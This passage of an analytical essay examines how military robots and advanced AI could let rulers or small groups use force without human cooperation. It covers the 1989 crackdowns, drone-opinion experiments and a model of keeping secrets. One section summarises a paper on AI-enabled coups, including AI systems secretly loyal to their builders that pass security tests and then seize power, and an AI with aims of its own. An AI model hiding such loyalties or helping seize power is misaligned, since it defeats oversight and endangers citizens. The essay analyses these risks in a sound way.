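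They expected soldiers to find it harder to shoot at unarmed people than at armed rebels, but nonviolent campaigns were not significantly more likely to produce defections. This result weakens the more hopeful idea that a peaceful crowd can usually win soldiers over, but not Arendt's argument, which requires only that soldiers' obedience matters.

The sociologist Sharon Erickson Nepstad compared a handful of uprisings in detail in *Nonviolent Revolutions* and similarly found that governments that kept their troops' loyalty were the least likely to collapse. Her cases include East Germany and China, which faced huge protests within months of each other in 1989.

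### Leipzig, October 1989

The East German government wanted to end the weekly demonstrations in Leipzig and openly threatened to use firearms. On 9 October at least 70,000 people marched anyway, and 8,000 members of the security forces were waiting for them, according to the city's Museum in der Runden Ecke. Many marchers feared the police would shoot, because they remembered what had happened in Beijing that June (BBC's *East Germany 1989*).

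Nobody fired. Museum in der Runden Ecke's *October 9, 1989* describes a decision by officials, not a refusal by soldiers. The police chief suggested a retreat after seeing the size of the crowd. Erich Honecker, the country's leader, couldn't be reached by telephone, so the acting secretary of the local Communist party used his own authority to revoke the order to take action. The forces withdrew at 6.35 p.m. Honecker resigned nine days later, and the Berlin Wall fell a month after the march.

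Leipzig still supports Arendt's argument, because Honecker depended on people who could decide against violence. But the decision rested with a few officials rather than 8,000 armed men, and we don't know what the men would have done if ordered to shoot. If Honecker could have commanded robots directly from Berlin, he wouldn't have needed the local secretary or the police chief. Robots could therefore remove the discretion of local officials as well as that of soldiers.

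Romania is a better example of soldiers changing sides. In December 1989 troops shot demonstrators in the city of Timișoara. Within days much of the army had joined the revolution, and the dictator Nicolae Ceaușescu fled the capital. Soldiers who obey at first can refuse a few days later, whereas a robot will keep behaving the same way unless somebody changes its instructions.

### Beijing, May and June 1989

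Some officers refused to help enforce martial law in Beijing in 1989. On 18 May General Xu Qinxian received an order to send 15,000 men of his 38th Group Army into the capital, with 200 to 300 armoured vehicles, to enforce it against student protesters. Human Rights in China's *The Case of Xu Qinxian Resisting the Martial Law Order* (2025), a transcript of his trial, records him telling the court that in war the battle lines were clear, but in Beijing good and bad people were mixed together. He said he had been unwilling to take part personally, but he had passed the order on to his army by telephone.

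The historian Torigian (2026), in *Obedience, Ambiguity, and Punishment*, adds that Xu's fellow officers persuaded him the next day to lead the troops after all, and he began preparing. He didn't know that the leadership had removed him from command the night before. The 38th Group Army went to Beijing without him, and he later spent four years in prison.

The army's first attempt to enter the city failed anyway. *Tales of Army Discord Show Tiananmen Square in a New Light* (Jacobs and Buckley, 2014) describes a 17-year-old soldier whose convoy of 10,000 men got stuck in a crowd on 20 May. For three days residents and students brought the soldiers food, escorted them to the toilet and told them that the protesters' cause was just. The commanders began to worry about their men's loyalty and pulled them out. Some cried as they left.

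The party then worked to secure its army's loyalty. It gave the troops about ten days of political instruction and disconnected many of the special telephones that senior officials used to talk to one another. It also mobilised between 180,000 and 250,000 troops from all over the country. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Losses in Tiananmen Square* reports that they came from 14 of China's 24 group armies, probably so that no single army or commander could dominate the capital.

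On 3 June the troops received orders to take the square "at any cost". One divisional commander kept his men in the suburbs and pretended that his radio was broken, but enough others obeyed to carry out the order. According to Jacobs and Buckley, estimates of civilian deaths range from hundreds to more than 1,000.

So the party's dependence on human soldiers delayed the massacre by two weeks and made it much harder to organise, but didn't prevent it. The residents could not have fed robots or persuaded them to stop. A crowd might still have blocked the road, but the commanders would have had no reason to fear that the machines might sympathise with it.

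Chinese leaders still care whether soldiers will obey. Torigian quotes an internal speech in which Xi Jinping said that in 1989 "not a single soldier was swayed by the enemy". The stories of Xu and the weeping soldiers suggest otherwise. Torigian wonders whether the army would kill for Xi as readily as it did for Deng Xiaoping, who had the prestige of a revolutionary leader. A ruler with the same doubt has a good reason to want robot soldiers that can't be swayed.

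Obedient soldiers don't guarantee success, however. In 1991 Indonesian troops in occupied East Timor fired on a peaceful funeral procession and killed more than 200 people. Stephan and Chenoweth describe how a British film-maker's footage of the massacre caused outrage around the world. The independence movement grew, foreign pressure on Indonesia increased, and in 1999 almost 80 per cent of East Timorese voters chose independence. Film of robots shooting mourners would probably cause at least as much outrage, but the outrage would have less effect on a ruler who needed neither foreign help nor his own people's cooperation.

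### Safer soldiers and foreign wars

A government that sends soldiers abroad usually has to worry about how voters will react if the soldiers die. If it sends robots instead, it may be quicker to start a war.

Walsh and Schulzke (2018), in *Drones and Support for the Use of Force*, explain the concern using a standard theory of why countries fight. Two countries can avoid a war if there is some agreement that both prefer to fighting, and the more a war would cost them, the more such agreements there are. For example, two countries might dispute land worth 100 to each. Each has an even chance of winning a war, and the war would cost each 20. Fighting is then worth 30 to each, so both would prefer any deal that gives the attacker between 30 and 70. If robots cut the attacker's costs to 5, it will no longer accept less than 45. Peace is still possible, but fewer deals are acceptable to both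 countries, and the attacker can demand more.

Walsh and Schulzke tested whether drones affect opinion in this way in a series of survey experiments in which Americans read invented news stories about military attacks. Drones did increase support for using force, partly because they kept soldiers safe. But people saw little difference between drones and crewed aircraft. If that is right, much of the change in public opinion may have come with bombers, and removing the pilot added little.

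Drones also made people less forgiving about civilian deaths. One experiment used 12 versions of a story about planned drone strikes on insurgents in Yemen. Support fell when the attackers couldn't be sure that all the victims would be fighters. This uncertainty affected support more than whether the insurgents had targeted the United States or only Yemen. Support also fell when people read that the strikes would break international law, but not consistently when they read that the strikes might. Governments rarely admit that an attack is clearly illegal, so the law probably restrains them less through public opinion than this experiment suggests.

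McDonald and Walsh (2020), in *The Costs of Conflict and Support for the Use of Force*, then cast doubt on the main effect. They pointed out that readers may imagine a different kind of conflict when a story is about drones instead of ground troops, for example one where soldiers would be in unusual danger. So in three new experiments they led people to believe that the weather had determined the choice between drones and troops. Support for the attack was then the same for both. James Walsh, who worked on both projects, was testing his own earlier result.

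This is good evidence against the simple claim that people back a war because their own soldiers are safe. But reading about a single attack is different from living through years of military funerals, and support for the American wars in Vietnam, Iraq and Afghanistan fell as casualties rose. Governments may also respond to risks that the public ignores. The United States has carried out hundreds of drone strikes since 2002, mostly in Pakistan. It probably would not have sent infantry on all those missions, though it might have sent crewed aircraft on some.

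The evidence also comes from one democracy. Russia's heavy losses in Ukraine haven't made President Vladimir Putin stop fighting.

### Seizing power with AI

A ruler who orders a massacre already has an army. In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar consider people who want to take power illegally. Davidson, who studies AI at the research institute Forethought, discussed the paper in an interview on the podcast AXRP, *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups* (2025).

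Someone who plans a coup today needs accomplices, and he needs most of the army to join him or stay out of the way. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar think that sufficiently advanced AI could do the accomplices' work, so that a very small group or even one person could take over an established democracy. They are worried about three ways in which this could happen:

- **Open loyalty to a leader.** A president or a general replaces officials and soldiers with AI systems that obey him alone.
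- **Secret loyalty.** The leaders of an AI project build systems that are secretly loyal to them. For example, military robots might pass the army's security tests and then carry out a coup once the army has deployed them.
- **Exclusive access.** A few people in a company or a government keep the most capable systems to themselves. They use them to develop weapons, plan, persuade people and break into computers until they are strong enough to take over.

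In Arendt's example, the robots are openly loyal to the man with the push button. She didn't consider secret loyalty, which would endanger rulers as well as their subjects. A president who buys robots because he doesn't trust his soldiers may face a greater threat from the manufacturer, which could build the robots to secretly obey it instead of him.

Military robots that can't replace soldiers in a war might still be good enough for a coup. In Ukraine, robots still need operators, mechanics and, usually, infantry. But coup plotters may only need to hold a few buildings in the capital for a few days, and their robots wouldn't have to survive months of artillery fire. The danger depends more on how much of the country's force is human than on how good the robots are. A thousand disloyal robots would be a much more serious problem for a country with 200 loyal soldiers nearby than for one with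 200,000.

The plotters would also have to trust their AI. Once they had got rid of the people who could check or fight it, they would be helpless if it failed or turned out to have aims of its own. That should make a sensible plotter hesitate, but a reckless one could end up handing the country to a system that nobody controls.

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar want AI companies to enforce rules against this kind of misuse, check their systems for secret loyalties, and share their most capable systems with several other parties. They want governments to adopt principles for their own use of advanced AI, supervise the companies more closely, and buy AI for critical systems from several independent suppliers. Checking for secret loyalties is probably the hardest of these, because a system built to pass the tests will behave well during them.

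### How many people can keep a secret?

A plot that needs fewer people is easier to hide. Suppose that everyone who takes part in carrying out an unlawful order has a 5 per cent chance of exposing it, whatever the others do. The chance that it stays secret is

S = (1 − q)^n

where q is each person's chance of exposing the order and n is the number of people. With ten drone operators, S is 0.95 multiplied by itself ten times, or about 60 per cent. With 1,000 soldiers it is practically zero.

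This result depends almost entirely on the assumption that each person's chance of talking is the same whatever the others do. In reality soldiers hear the same speeches, fear the same punishments and watch one another. If there is a 90 per cent chance that the army is so frightened that nobody will talk, and a 10 per cent chance that the mood is rebellious and each person has a 50 per cent chance of talking, then each person's overall chance is still 5 per cent, but the chance that nobody talks is at least 90 per cent, however large the army is.

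| People involved | Secret survives if people act independently | Secret survives if they share a mood |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 60% | 90% |
| 100 | 0.6% | 90% |
| 1,000 | practically 0% | 90% |

If people share a mood, raising their number from ten to 1,000 makes almost no difference to the chance that someone talks. Most armies probably fall somewhere between the two columns. A ruler can also choose ten operators far more carefully than 1,000 soldiers. If each of the ten has only a 1 per cent chance of talking, there is about a 90 per cent chance that none of them will, even when they act independently.

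Exposing a massacre is also much easier than preventing one, because one soldier with a telephone can expose it, but nearly all of them have to refuse to prevent it. If 200,000 soldiers each had an independent 5 per cent chance of refusing, about 10,000 would refuse and 190,000 would obey, and the ruler could predict those numbers almost exactly. So soldiers who decide independently are good at revealing secrets but can do almost nothing to stop a determined ruler, because stopping him requires them to refuse together.

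That fits Arendt's view of power as the ability to act together, which also explains much of what the Chinese leadership did in 1989. The planned crackdown wasn't much of a secret, and party leaders were more afraid that refusals would spread than that the plan would leak. Cutting off the telephones made it harder for officials with doubts to find one another. Rumours of refusal could also make soldiers prepare to fight rather than refuse. One radar operator took a rifle and extra ammunition because he feared his unit would have to fight the 38th Group Army.

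### One person can be a human in control

Arendt's man with a push button could meet most definitions of meaningful human control without needing anyone's support. Rules that require a human decision can be fully satisfied by one person's decision, but a ruler depends on other people only when their agreement is also needed. To preserve that dependence, a country would need rules that make it impossible for a small group to use a large force, and these rules would have to survive a ruler who wants to get rid of them.

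The simplest idea is to require approval from several people. A law might allow armed robots to act against citizens only if three officers agree. If each officer has an independent 20 per cent chance of approving an unlawful order, there is only a 0.8 per cent chance that all three will approve it. But a president who can replace any officer who refuses needs, on average, only 15 candidates to find three who will approve. Replacement can also be quick, as it was when Xu lost his command in one night. The officers would therefore need protection from dismissal, and someone other than the president should choose at least some of them.

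A rule that requires several people to act together can easily fail to restrain the person who gives the orders. American nuclear missile crews work in pairs so that no single officer can launch, but the president alone can order a launch. Requiring more people to approve the order would slow it down, which could be disastrous during a surprise attack. Delay is a much weaker objection when a government wants to use robots against its own citizens, because a protest rarely has to be dispersed within minutes.

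Machines could also refuse unlawful orders. In its January 2026 constitution for its model Claude, Anthropic argues, much as Arendt did, that people who seized power illegitimately used to need the cooperation of many others, including soldiers and officials, and that AI could remove this check. It therefore wants Claude to refuse to help with such seizures of power, as a soldier might refuse to fire on peaceful protesters, even if the request comes from Anthropic.

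Robots that run the same software will tend to refuse orders together, which is a big advantage over human soldiers, who find this very hard to do. For the same reason, whoever controls the software could make all of the robots obey with a single update. A government could also order a different model that doesn't refuse. Anthropic's constitution covers the company's general-purpose models but not every specialised one, and it doesn't bind other companies.

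Unlawful orders are also hard to define. The Chinese government had declared martial law before the killings in Beijing, and a court convicted Xu, not the officers who obeyed. A robot that accepted the government's view of the law would have gone into the city. A robot that decided for itself might have refused, but it might also refuse a lawful order to defend the country, perhaps because an enemy had tricked it. Generals won't want such a weapon, and citizens may not either, because an army that nobody can overrule is also dangerous.

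Divided command would give different people control of different forces. An army, a national guard and regional police could each have their own robots, with software from different suppliers and no shared controls. This protects well against secret loyalty, because a dishonest engineer at one company would control only some of the machines. It protects less against a president who commands all of them. Deng also used units from many armies, which probably made him safer by keeping any one general from becoming too strong.

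The forces could restrain a president only if some of them answered to somebody else, such as regional governments. The divided forces might then fight each other. Human soldiers sometimes prevent this by refusing to shoot at their countrymen, but robots would refuse only if instructed to. Divided forces are also worse at fighting a foreign enemy, which is why most countries put their armies under one command.

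A country could try to ensure that using force at home still takes many people by requiring one human operator for each armed robot it uses there. A government that wanted to replace the 8,000 men in Leipzig with robots would then need at least 8,000 people willing to fire. The rule wouldn't apply abroad, so it would do little to weaken the country in war. But the operators could sit hundreds of kilometres away, where no one could bring them food or argue with them. And if software already let one operator run 20 robots in wartime, a ruler who had trouble finding 8,000 willing people could break the rule and use only 400.
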